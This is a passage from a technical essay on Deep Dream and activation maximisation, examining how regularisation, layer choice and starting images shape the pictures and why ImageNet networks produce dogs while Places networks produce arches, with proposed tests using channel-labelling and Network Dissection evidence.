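In both columns, the penalty for alternating noise is a hundred times the penalty for an edge. With β = 1, the penalty for an edge is no larger than for a gradual rise, so edges stay sharp, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructed images. They chose β = 2, which removed the spikes but made the images blurrier, as expected when the penalty for an edge is a hundred times that for a gradual rise. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect and also discourages genuine edges. Nguyen and colleagues got equally good results by combining blur with jitter and reducing the blur during the run.

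A related trick changes the gradient but not the objective. The method in izgzhen's copy of Mordvintsev's notebook splits the gradient into coarse and fine components, scales them all to equal strength and recombines them. Coarse shapes then no longer lag behind the noise, and ten steps per octave are enough for a smooth picture. *Feature Visualization* questions whether this counts as a regulariser, because fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps favouring them. The change does not move the objective's peaks, but it can alter which peak the ascent reaches. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) makes the same point about running the ascent on an image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

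The second family, random transformations, includes jitter. These transformations move the image before each step, so a pattern that excites the network only when every pixel is in exactly the right place gains little. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* combined two rounds of jitter, of up to 16 and 8 pixels, with random scaling by up to 5% and rotation by up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps. Such methods were still in use in 2026, when *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applied jitter, rotation and scaling, together with total variation and a frequency filter, to networks that generate images.

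A learned prior is a second model, trained on real images, that restricts the search, for example to pictures that an image generator can produce. This gives the most photographic results, but it may be impossible to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator. *VITAL* (2025) restricts the search less, by pulling the picture's activations towards the distribution that real images produce.

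The trade-off exists for weaker constraints too. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that activation maximisation tends to fill an image with fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, because each step strengthens the ostriches already there and starts new ones. They got mostly single, central objects by starting with heavy smoothing and later updating the centre of the image more than the edges. The pictures look more like ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object in the middle. But because these settings produce the single object, it isn't evidence that the network has learned how many ostriches a picture should contain.

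There is some evidence that people find regularised images easier to understand. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 25 photographs from the activations of four AlexNet layers, using no, weak or strong regularisation. They showed pairs of the results to 13 people and asked which image's content was easier to understand. At least a little regularisation helped at every layer, and strong regularisation did clearly better for very deep layers. However, an image can be easy to understand and still misrepresent the network.

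Deep Dream is near the weak end of this range, and it is not obvious why it needs so little regularisation. Odena and colleagues suggest that artefacts from many channels, positions and sizes partly cancel one another, though no one has measured how much each contributes. This is a better explanation than the smoothness of the starting photograph, because blbadger got only added noise when raising the score of a single class, a bird called the junco, from a natural image without any smoothing. Single channels usually need stronger regularisers than whole layers do, so a dream and a set of channel pictures from the same layer may differ partly because of their settings.

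### Which layer

The choice of layer most visibly affects the content of the image. Low layers produce strokes and ornament, while high layers produce parts of objects or whole objects. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* demonstrates this on the sky photograph, where the lower layer "inception_3b/5x5_reduce" produces edges and textures that look like an impressionist painting. However, this target is only one branch of a block, while the default target is a whole block's output, so the pictures they produce differ in more than layer depth.

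Mahendran and Vedaldi compared more layers, using a photograph of a red fox. They applied their caricature method, which keeps the photograph's original activations as fixed weights, to an ImageNet classifier called VGG-M. The first layers only intensified the colours. The second convolutional layer brought out long lines, the fourth round shapes, and the fifth the fox's head. Higher layers added several fox heads to the background.

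The progression is less regular from one layer to the next. blbadger ran Deep Dream with GoogLeNet on pictures generated by maximising single classes. Maximising layer 4a added eyes and fur to most of them, and 4b added animal faces. Layer 4c added more bridges, doors and trees to the "stoplight" picture, but it added animal faces to the "volcano" picture. Layer 5a, the highest of the four, added little beyond general texture. These runs maximised the plain sum of activations and used no jitter, so the default procedure might give different results. Even so, they are a reason to run neighbouring layers before drawing conclusions about the whole network from one layer.

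*Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) shows how easy it is to read too much into such a series. It runs Inception V3, one layer at a time, on a picture of the Aztec sun stone, a disc covered in carved circles with two serpents around its rim. Spheres appear for one layer and snakeskin for another, and the paper concludes that the first layer has learned the concept of a sphere. But Deep Dream amplifies what a layer already finds in the image, so both patterns may reflect the carvings. To support such a conclusion, the same layer would have to produce the same pattern from quite different photographs.

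### The starting image

The starting photograph affects the result, as in the examples from Mordvintsev and colleagues' June 2015 post, where horizons become towers and leaves become birds. Nguyen and colleagues studied this effect more systematically, with single units of a network much like AlexNet. For each class, they sorted the training images into ten groups of similar pictures, averaged 15 images from the middle of each group, and started the ascent from that blurred average. From different averages, the ascent for the "bell pepper" unit produced a single red pepper on white, several red peppers together, or green peppers on the plant. A single run would have shown only one of these images, though all of them excite the unit.

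Nguyen and colleagues also started from blends of two photographs. The result usually resembled one type of picture or the other, seldom a mixture, as one would expect if the objective has separate peaks. The starting image did not always determine which peak the optimisation reached. For example, a photograph of a stuffed pepper turned into a whole pepper. The researchers suggest that whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common in the training images, but they also consider that the network may never have linked stuffing to peppers. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

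For some units, the ascent produced nearly the same picture from any start. For one unit in a layer just below the class scores, it turned averaged images of things as different as photocopiers and trucks into a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. The real photographs that strongly activate this unit include photocopiers and trucks, which the ascent never produced, so calling it a dog unit would be misleading. A pattern that appears from every start is probably among the things that activate the target most easily, but other things may also activate it strongly.

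These results are for single units under a strong smoothness penalty, so they apply to whole layers only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a layer's objective can also have many peaks, and probably has more of them because a layer has hundreds of channels.

### Noise, zooming and guides

Starting from noise removes the photograph's influence. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used activation maximisation to check whether directions in a layer matched concepts such as "corgi" or "knitted texture". It started from a random image, as is usual, to avoid an arbitrary choice of image. The noise still influences the result, though. In izgzhen's copy, for instance, the starting noise is almost uniform grey, with values between 100 and 101. Channels whose ReLU output is zero on such an image contribute nothing to the gradient at first, so the start favours some channels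 over others. Different noise can also lead to different results. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran one unit from four random starts and got what looked like four variants of a vehicle's wheel.

Repeated zooming is another way to remove most of the original photograph from the result. The loop in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* runs the entire 40-step procedure, saves the frame, enlarges its centre by about 5% and starts again, 100 times. The photograph disappears largely because each zoom keeps only 95% of the width. By frame 30 the picture shows the middle 23% of the original width, and by frame 100 it shows what was once a strip about six pixels wide.

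The notebook treats recurring patterns as a sign of basins of attraction, but a single sequence of frames is weak evidence for such basins. Each frame starts from an enlarged version of the previous one, so a dog in frame 50 and a dog in frame 51 are not two independent observations. The zoom also affects the result, because it keeps enlarging old patterns and makes room for new small ones. The treatment of the gradient can change which peaks the ascent reaches, so how often a pattern appears may depend on the optimiser as well as on the network. To find out which patterns are attractors, one would run many sequences from unrelated starting images and compare only their late frames.

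A guide image lets a person choose part of the content. The notebook presents guides as a way to get more variety, but notes that a large guide may need shrinking first because the network may not detect its features otherwise. blbadger instead steers dreams by class, adding the gradient of a class score to that of the layer and blurring the image slightly every few steps. Targeting "bubble" with layer 4c produced bubbles, a house and some animals. Since blbadger chose the bubbles, only the house and the animals could be evidence of what the layer favours.

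### Settings for evidence

A researcher using Deep Dream as evidence should choose the settings before seeing any results and use them for every run, rather than changing them until a good picture appears, as an artist can. The 2015 defaults are a sensible choice, with the squared objective and without guides, class targets or learned priors. The zoom loop is also best left out or treated as a separate experiment. A comparison of two networks should keep everything else the same, including the image sizes and the number of steps.

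Each layer needs runs from noise and from a range of photographs, including some without animals or buildings, using many random seeds. The 2015 code doesn't fix a seed for its jitter, so two runs on the same photograph can differ, and a single picture can't show by how much. Twenty noise starts are enough to be useful. If none of the 20 resulting images contains an arch, arches probably turn up in fewer than about 14% of such runs, at the 95% confidence level. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since a 250-step run in TensorFlow's tutorial took 12 seconds.

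Researchers should keep and report all the pictures, because selecting among them can easily create a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues say they picked many of their examples by hand to show variety. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead showed the first few filters of each layer, whatever they looked like, and found that many of the patterns had no clear meaning.

The record should also include the objective's value at every step of every octave. The 2015 notebook prints the octave, the step and the image size, but not the objective, which fchollet's program does print. In the last octave of that program's run, the objective was still rising by about 0.3 per step, from 8.80 to 9.10 at the end, so the ascent was far from finished when it stopped. The number of steps therefore affects the result. Two dreams that stopped at very different points in their ascent are hard to compare, even if both had 40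 steps.

The layer's total activation also doesn't show which channels rose. blbadger tracked the average activation of each channel and found that many had not risen at all after three octaves, partly because channels that need opposite changes to a pixel cancel each other out. Recording each channel's share of the sum of squares before and after the run shows which shares grew most. Those channels can then be maximised one at a time to see whether they produce the same dogs or arches on their own.

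## Why ImageNet networks produce dogs and Places networks produce arches

The layer objective contains nothing about dogs or arches, so the explanation has to start with the photographs and labels in the two collections.

### The dogs in ImageNet

The ImageNet contest had fewer dogs when it began. Russakovsky and colleagues recount that for the first contest, in 2010, the organisers picked 1,000 categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 contestants also had to mark where each object was, so the organisers changed 321 classes, dropping ones like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. They then kept the list fixed, so GoogLeNet was trained on the same classes in 2014.

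Hertzmann notes in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* that earlier collections for such fine distinctions had used birds or clothing, but gives no reason for the switch to dogs. The digital-art organisation Rhizome (2015) guessed that dog breeds might appeal to the general public.

Russakovsky and colleagues put the number of breeds at 120, but the full class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* has 118 domestic breeds, from number 151 (Chihuahua) to number 268 (Mexican hairless). Miller also gives 118. Adding the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog makes 121. The figure of 120 may come from a side contest held the same year. ImageNet's slides on the 2012 contest list 120 dog classes for it, with about 200 training images each. Rhizome traced the dogs in Deep Dream to this side contest, but GoogLeNet was trained on the main list, which has far more pictures of each breed.

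A count of the whole list gives these groups:

| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Domestic dogs | 118 |
| Other mammals | 100 |
| Birds | 59 |
| Other animals | 121 |
| People | 3 |
| Everything else | 599 |

Animals therefore make up 398 of the 1,000 classes. Their share of the images is about the same, because the classes are nearly equal in size. No class has more than 1,300 training images, and the total of 1,281,167 is only 18,833 short of 1,000 full classes. Dogs make up between 10.5% of the images, if the dog classes account for the entire shortfall, and 12.0%, if they account for none of it, so Hertzmann's figure of 12% is about right. The same calculation gives 39 to 40% for all animals.

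In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues explained the animals in the clouds by saying that the network was "trained mostly on images of animals". That is wrong for the standard ImageNet set, where more than 500 of the 1,000 classes are man-made things, but the post doesn't name the training set behind that picture, so they may have meant a different one. If frequency alone decided what appears in a dream, a network trained on the standard set should produce more tools, vehicles and furniture, taken together, than animals.

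### The arches in Places

The labels in Places include "arch", "rock arch" and "tower". Zhou and colleagues took their list of scenes from an earlier collection called SUN, whose creators had searched about 70,000 words for those that could complete phrases such as "I am in a place". Most of the labels are ordinary names for rooms, buildings and landscapes.

The "arch" label alone can't account for many of the arches. In the 205-class version of Places, no class has more than 15,000 training images, so "arch" makes up at most 0.6% of the total, while dogs make up over 10% of ImageNet. ImageNet also has classes for "triumphal arch", "steel arch bridge", "viaduct", "palace" and "dome". The "palace" and "dome" classes make it less odd that an ImageNet network put a domed capitol in the park at Columbus Circle.

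Windows are an even clearer case. A channel that responds to windows can help a Places network recognise palaces, churches, offices, bedrooms and many other scenes, because windows are visible in photographs of them. Places has no window label, since a window is not a kind of place, whereas ImageNet has both "window screen" and "window shade". The label names alone would therefore suggest that windows appear in dreams from ImageNet rather than from Places.

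One can put a rough number on this. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of the photographs, and always present or always absent for any given label, then knowing whether it is there provides

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the label, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose that windows appear in all photographs of 50 of the 205 scene types and in no others, and that all types are equally common. A window channel then provides 0.80 bits per photograph on average. A channel that responds only to photographs labelled "arch" provides 0.04 bits. The figure of 50 is invented, but the large gap doesn't depend on its exact value. Training has much more use for a part that recurs across a fair number of labels than for one that is unique to a single label. A dream is therefore better evidence of what helps to tell the classes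 apart than of what the classes are.

Arches probably benefit in the same way, since they also occur in churches, palaces and monasteries.

### How the training data could favour dogs

Hertzmann's main explanation, which he credits to one of ImageNet's creators, is that the network produces dogs because it has seen so many of them, much as a person who saw dogs 12% of the time would have "dogs on the brain". A plausible mechanism is that every photograph contributes to the gradient that adjusts the filters, and roughly one in nine shows a dog, so filters that help with dogs are adjusted often. But this explanation doesn't easily account for man-made things, which are more common than animals in the training set but less common in the dreams.

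The number of dog labels might matter separately from the number of dog pictures. If 140,000 photographs shared the single label "dog", a network would only have to tell dogs from everything else, but with 118 labels for the same photographs it also has to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. In ImageNet the two quantities are nearly impossible to separate, because every class has about the same number of pictures.

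The many dog labels require many dog features only because the breeds are hard to tell apart. Choosing one class out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Recognising a dog provides 3.1 of those bits, and identifying its breed provides the other 6.9. Training usually measures a network's error on a photograph as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class. On photographs of dogs, a network that recognised every dog but could only guess the breed would therefore still have more than two thirds of the error of a network that guessed among all 1,000 classes. Teapots have a single label, so the error on them falls to zero once the network recognises a teapot.

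The 2012 change made this part of the task much larger. If the organisers added 90 breeds to reach 118, they started with about 28. Guessing among 28 breeds gives an error of 4.8 bits on 2.8% of the photographs, or 0.13 bits averaged over the whole set. Guessing among 118 gives an error of 6.9 bits on 11.8% of them, or 0.81 bits averaged over the set. The roughly fourfold increase in breeds therefore produced a sixfold increase in the error a network could remove by learning to tell them apart.

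An entry in the 2012 side contest gives some idea of which features help with breeds. Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-grained Categorization*, built a classifier from hand-designed features rather than learned ones. Because dogs' bodies take so many shapes in photographs, they concentrated on the head, which their program found by looking for three dark circles in a triangle, the two eyes and the nose. They then tested each kind of feature separately on the 120 classes, where random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time:

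| Feature | Correct breed |
|---|---|
| Shape, whole image | 21.6% |
| Shape, head region only | 9.1% |
| Fine texture, such as fur (best of three scales) | 10.3% |
| Colour | 6.2% |
| All combined | 27.6% |

The head and the fur each contain a good deal of information about the breed, even when measured with fairly crude features. Colour is less informative, perhaps because it can vary widely within one breed, as it does in Great Danes. These results make it plausible that a network trained to separate 118 breeds would develop many channels for fur, snouts and eyes, which also fill the dreams, but they don't show which features GoogLeNet learned. Rhizome went further and connected the eyes in Deep Dream with the head detector itself, but GoogLeNet contains no such detector and learned only from the photographs and their labels.

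People also find dog breeds hard to tell apart. Russakovsky and colleagues compared GoogLeNet with a trained human annotator, who did slightly better, and found that most of the human errors came from missing fine distinctions or not knowing that a class existed. In one of their examples, a person who has seen only black kelpies might wrongly decide that a brown one isn't a kelpie.

The need for fine distinctions explains arches less well. Zhou and colleagues found 53 pairs of scene types that the people sorting their photographs tended to confuse, but their examples are mostly landscapes, rooms and roads, such as "canyon" and "mountain" or "operating room" and "hospital room". An arch would not help anyone distinguish the scenes in any of these examples.

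### Parts that many classes share

Hertzmann also suggests that household objects may be rare in dreams because they look so different from one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, he writes, but a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. A channel that responds to eyes can help the network recognise most of the 398 animal classes, while a channel that responds to the ribs of an umbrella helps with about one class.

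Hertzmann offers this explanation only as a possibility, but it fits what he reports about the dreams. Besides animals, they contain buildings and vehicles, which share parts such as windows and wheels. The explanation also fits the Places network, where each label accounts for a small share of the images and the recurring parts are architectural. No other explanation based on the training data fits both networks as well.

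Shared parts such as eyes and fur may explain why animals appear more often than household objects, but they don't explain why the animals are so often dogs. Eyes and fur would help just as much with monkeys and bears, and there are 100 classes of other mammals. We still need the dog breeds among the training classes to explain why dogs are more common than other animals.

### Eight channels against one

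The objective also plays a part, because it can turn a modest majority of channels into near-total dominance. Suppose that eight channels of a layer respond to dog-like texture and one responds to a teapot. All nine have an activation of 0.1, and all are equally sensitive to the pixels. Let *u* be the amount of dog-like texture in the image and *v* the amount of teapot, and let each channel's activation equal the amount of its pattern. Then

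$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(8u^2 + v^2), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial u} = 8u = 0.8, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial v} = v = 0.1$$

The pull towards the dog is eight times as strong as the pull towards the teapot, although no dog channel is more active than the teapot channel. With a step size of 0.1 and no normalisation, each step multiplies *u* by 1.8 and *v* by only 1.1, so the gap widens:

| Steps | Each dog channel | Teapot channel | Ratio of the pulls |
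|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 13 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 0.16 | 94 to 1 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 0.26 | 1,100 to 1 |

The eight channels act together like a single channel with a gain of √8, or about 2.8. In a real run, normalised steps and the limits on pixel values slow this growth. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, the pull would stay at 8 to 1, and after ten steps the dog channels would be at 8.1 and the teapot channel at 1.1.

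Deep Dream might produce dogs even from a photograph of a teapot. Suppose the teapot channel starts at 1.0 and each dog channel at 0.1. On the first step, the teapot channel's pull is stronger than the dog channels' combined pull, by 1.0 to 0.8. On the second step, the dog channels' pull is stronger, by 1.44 to 1.1, and after five steps each dog channel is more active than the teapot channel. This happens only if the photograph activates the dog channels at least faintly.

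The example makes one assumption that deserves more attention, namely that the same change to the pixels raises all eight dog channels. Real channels would overlap only partly. One might respond to floppy ears, another to wet noses. Let each channel have a pattern of length 1, and let *r* be the inner product between the patterns of any two dog channels, so that *r* = 0 means no overlap and *r* = 1 means identical patterns. If the teapot's pattern overlaps with none of them, each step multiplies the dog activations by 1 + 0.1(1 + 7*r*). After ten steps from equal activations, the result is:

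| Overlap *r* | Growth per step | Dog channel relative to teapot channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 138 to 1 |

Without any overlap, the eight dog channels don't strengthen each other. The image gains eight dog-related patterns and only one teapot, but no dog pattern grows stronger than the teapot. With an overlap of one half, each dog channel is 16 times as active as the teapot channel.

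The shared parts Hertzmann describes may lead training to produce many channels for similar patterns. The objective then favours these channels both because there are many of them and because they reinforce one another. An equal number of equally active channels for unrelated household objects would not get this second boost.

The numbers are made up, and we would have to measure whether GoogLeNet has a surplus of dog channels. The objective also can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure produces arches when the network is trained on Places.

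### Why people rarely appear

Dreams are not full of human faces, even though many photographs on the internet show people. The training set has only three classes of people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver), which together have at most 3,900 images, or 0.3% of the total. Rhizome mistakenly thought that the set contained no people at all.

As Hertzmann notes, people may also appear in photographs with other labels. People are presumably wearing many of the lab coats, academic gowns and bikinis. But a face doesn't help much in telling a lab coat from an academic gown, because it is about as likely to appear above either. Hugging Face cites a study in which blurring the faces in ImageNet lowered accuracy by only about 0.6%, so recognising faces can't have mattered much for the task. The weightlifter's arm in Google's pictures of dumbbells, by contrast, does help identify the object.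 Arms appear in all sorts of photographs, but an arm in that position is a good sign of a dumbbell.

The absence of people counts against the idea that a network simply reproduces whatever it has seen most often. It also results from the organisers' choice of classes. According to Hugging Face, the full ImageNet collection has 2,832 categories of people, which contain about 8.3% of its images. If the organisers had added 90 of those categories in 2012 instead of dog breeds, Deep Dream might have become known for producing faces.

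### What the two networks can't separate

Architecture alone is unlikely to explain why one network produces dogs and the other arches, because both kinds of dream can come from GoogLeNet. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet on Places, and Google labelled its Places dreams "Places205-GoogLeNet".

Nearly everything about the training data differs, however:

| | ImageNet | Places, 205 classes |
|---|---|---|
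| Training images | 1,281,167 | 2,448,873 |
| Images per class | 732 to 1,300 | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| What most labels name | an object or animal | a type of scene |

The photographs in Places are also more varied than those in ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues took 88 scene types that occur in ImageNet, Places and SUN, showed people a pair of photographs from each collection, and asked which pair was most alike. People chose the pair from Places in 17% of trials and the pair from ImageNet in 33%.

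The biggest difficulty is that the photographs and the labels changed together. The ImageNet and Places teams both found their pictures by typing the label names into search engines. The ImageNet team searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", for example. Adding a label therefore also adds photographs of that thing. A Places network might produce arches because its photographs contain so many of them, or because arches help to predict the labels, and the dreams would look the same either way.

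The causes within ImageNet are just as hard to separate. When the organisers added the 90 dog breeds, they raised the share of dog pictures, the number of dog labels and the need for fine distinctions all at once. Hertzmann also shows images from a network trained on cars, which contain different structures again, but both the photographs and the labels were different for that network too. To separate these causes, one would have to change either the photographs or the labels while keeping the other the same.

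## How to test whether the training data explain the images

If the training data explain what appears in Deep Dream images, two networks that differ only in their training data should produce different things. One can check this by counting what appears in each network's images. The pictures in Google's posts aren't enough to answer the question, because the engineers chose which ones to show.

### Counting dogs and arches

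For a careful comparison, a researcher would run Deep Dream on three copies of GoogLeNet: one trained on ImageNet, one trained on Places, and one untrained, with random weights. All three should use the default layer and the same noise images, random shifts and settings. The average colour to subtract differs between the two training sets, so the researcher should generate the noise first and then subtract the appropriate average.

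The untrained network is a control for measuring how often people report dogs in images from a network that has learned nothing from photographs. Any dogs they report come from the procedure, the network's structure or the viewers' imagination. However, the control's images may look so different from the others that labellers soon recognise them. A closer control would be a network trained on ImageNet's photographs with randomly shuffled labels.

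The labellers shouldn't know which network made which image, or what the researcher expects. Each should see a small, mixed selection, since someone who has just seen forty dogs will expect another. Labellers should describe what they see in their own words before ticking items on a list fixed in advance. An item should count only if most of an image's labellers report it.

Labellers may often disagree. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked people to label optimised images of single units in AlexNet. Five or six people looked at 100 images for each unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of them said yes for only 4.3% of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the class scores. The images came from a method with a learned prior, so they looked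 more like photographs than dreams do, but a dream may be easier to label because one clear dog anywhere in it is enough.

Suppose that each network produces 100 images from 100 noise starts, with these made-up results:

| Images labelled as containing | ImageNet | Places | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 72 | 6 | 3 |
| An arch | 9 | 58 | 4 |

The ImageNet network leads the Places network on dogs by 66 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 56 to 76), and the Places network leads on arches by 49 points (about 38 to 60). The test needs both leads, because a network that produced more of both might just make more recognisable pictures. When about half the images contain something, a gap of up to 14 points could easily come from the choice of starting images. The gap between 6 dogs and 3 is also too small to show that the Places network produces dogs at all.

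These intervals cover only the variation between starts. A hundred images from one ImageNet network are evidence about only that network, and another training run from different random weights might give different results. The researcher should therefore train several networks on each collection. With three of each, all the ImageNet networks would rank above all the Places networks for dogs by chance alone one time in 20, and with five of each, one time in 252.

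### Photographs that excite a whole layer

One can also find which unmodified photographs activate a layer most strongly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this with two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. They showed both networks about 100,000 ImageNet test photographs and 108,000 scene photographs from SUN, and for each layer picked out the 100 with the highest average activation.

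| Share of the top 100 that came from ImageNet | ImageNet network | Places network |
|---|---|---|
| After the second convolutional layer | 55% | 47% |
| Last layer before the class scores | 78% | 24% |

If a layer's activation didn't depend on which dataset an image came from, about 48% of the images selected for it would come from ImageNet. The low layers of both networks are close to that figure, but the networks differ markedly from the fourth convolutional layer onwards. This is fairly direct evidence that training data shape the response of whole layers, although the test uses the mean activation instead of the sum of squares and doesn't distinguish dogs from other objects. The dream comparison can therefore test a second prediction, that images made with a low layer should look much the same for both networks.

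### What people call the channels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues then examined single channels. To find the part of a photograph that activated a channel, they covered one small patch at a time, in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how the activation changed. They showed paid workers those regions from the 60 photographs that activated the channel most. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the pictures that didn't fit. About 60% of the channels in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their pictures.

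In the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 channels responded to dogs, and several more to parts of dogs, such as legs. In the Places network, 15 channels responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. In their later paper on the Places collection, Zhou and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two AlexNets but give no counts. The ImageNet network had more channels for the heads of dogs and people, and the Places network had more for beds, chairs and buildings.

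The fifteen channels for whole dogs make up 6% of the layer, while dogs make up about 12% of the training photographs. These channels are therefore not overrepresented, though the channels for parts of dogs add to them. But even a modest number can be enough, because the layer objective compounds small advantages. Fifteen channels whose patterns overlap by only one half would gain the same lead over a single teapot channel as the eight identical dog channels in the earlier example.

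The channels that respond to people's heads fit less well, because the network evidently has them, yet human faces are rare in ImageNet dreams. Either there are too few of these channels to show up against the others, or a list of a layer's channels poorly predicts what its dreams contain.

The 2014 study also gives evidence on whether a network learns what is common or what is useful. Using 8,220 SUN photographs with every object marked, Zhou and colleagues found that the number of channels for each object in the Places network correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which it is the most informative object (0.84) than with how often it occurs (0.54). This supports the view that shared, informative parts matter more than frequency alone, though the two overlap because common objects are often informative too.

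In another test, they removed pieces of each photograph until the Places network no longer recognised the scene. The last recognisable version of a bedroom still contained the bed in 87% of cases and a window in 21%, so windows help the network recognise bedrooms, but much less than beds do.

### Matching channels to labelled regions

Having people name channels is slow, and the names depend on who is asked. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a program and a collection of photographs called Broden. People had already outlined and named objects, parts and materials in these photographs, while textures and scenes had labels for the whole picture. There are 1,197 concepts in all. For each channel, the program works as follows:

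1. Run every photograph through the network and find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the region above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the total area that they cover together, added up over the photographs. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
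4. Call the channel a detector for the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The threshold is low. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and people have labelled 1,000 pixels as "dog", an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, because the two regions together cover 1,923 pixels and 77 divided by 1,923 is 0.04. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

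The fixed 0.5% also limits which concepts can pass. If the strong responses are spread evenly over the collection, even a perfect detector fails when its concept covers less than about 0.02% of the labelled area, because the area it marks is more than 25 times the area of the concept. A channel that responds only to terriers could also fail, because it misses most of the area labelled "dog".

Bau and colleagues had people check a program's labels for the channels of a Places AlexNet. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37%. People had described one channel in the fourth layer as responding to windows, but the program labelled it "chequered". Such disagreements matter when explaining why windows appear in dreams.

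### How many channels share a concept

The usual summary of Network Dissection results is the number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts detected by at least one channel. By this measure, Bau and colleagues rank VGG and ResNet above GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet above AlexNet. They also rank Places above ImageNet as training data. But a layer with one dog channel gets the same score for "dog" as a layer with a hundred, whereas the number of dog channels matters for Deep Dream because each one adds to the sum of squares.

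Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give both totals for objects in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Object detectors | Different objects | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

The ResNet trained on Places detects more kinds of object, but the one trained on ImageNet has more object detectors in total, and so more channels on average for each kind. In both networks trained on ImageNet, more channels detect dogs than any other object, as the training-data explanation predicts.

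The most common object detectors in the Places networks fit that explanation less well. They detect water in AlexNet and, surprisingly, aeroplanes in ResNet. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Network Dissection, also lists six tree channels and five grass channels in a Places AlexNet. If the number of channels decided what fills a dream, Places networks should produce seas, lawns and aircraft at least as readily as arches. These networks are not GoogLeNet, and Network Dissection can only find concepts that people labelled in Broden, but the mismatch is still a reason not to predict a dream's contents from a list of detectors alone.

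For GoogLeNet, Gale and colleagues list the channels that Network Dissection links to buses in block 4e, two blocks above Deep Dream's default layer. The list has 25 of the block's 832 channels for the version trained on ImageNet and 17 for the version trained on Places. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are buses, so in the ImageNet version 3% of the channels correspond to 0.3% of the classes. Either a few classes can take up many channels, or the threshold is low enough to include channels that respond to large vehicles in general. The same list for dogs would provide a rough check on whether GoogLeNet has the surplus of dog channels assumed in the eight-against-one example.

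Places networks can also respond to dogs. Bau and colleagues show a channel in block 4e of a Places GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs. The two kinds of network therefore differ only in degree, and a Places network might well produce a dog if the starting image were a photograph of one.

### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a Places AlexNet, applied a random rotation to their activations and ran the program again on the 256 mixtures. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers above.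 The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

This is good evidence that training tends to line up nameable concepts with single channels. But Deep Dream would produce the same pictures from the rotated layer, even though most of its unique detectors had gone, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squares that Deep Dream maximises. The number of detectors can therefore support an explanation of the dreams, but it can't replace a count of what the dreams contain.

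### Retraining a network on the other collection

Two finished networks may differ for reasons other than their training data, such as their starting weights. To avoid this problem, Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed the channels of a single AlexNet trained on ImageNet as they continued training it on Places. They then retrained a Places network on ImageNet.

In the first experiment, a channel that had responded to white dogs shifted to "white", then "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. Two other dog channels became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in Places scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the reverse experiment, several channels became dog detectors, including one that had first responded to hair.

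Just over half of the 256 channels kept their concept, 139 in the first experiment and 135 in the second. Of the 117 that changed when training moved from ImageNet to Places, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours, while 13 moved to a similar type of object and 8 showed no clear similarity. Training evidently reuses what the network has already learned, which helps explain the white dog's change into a waterfall.

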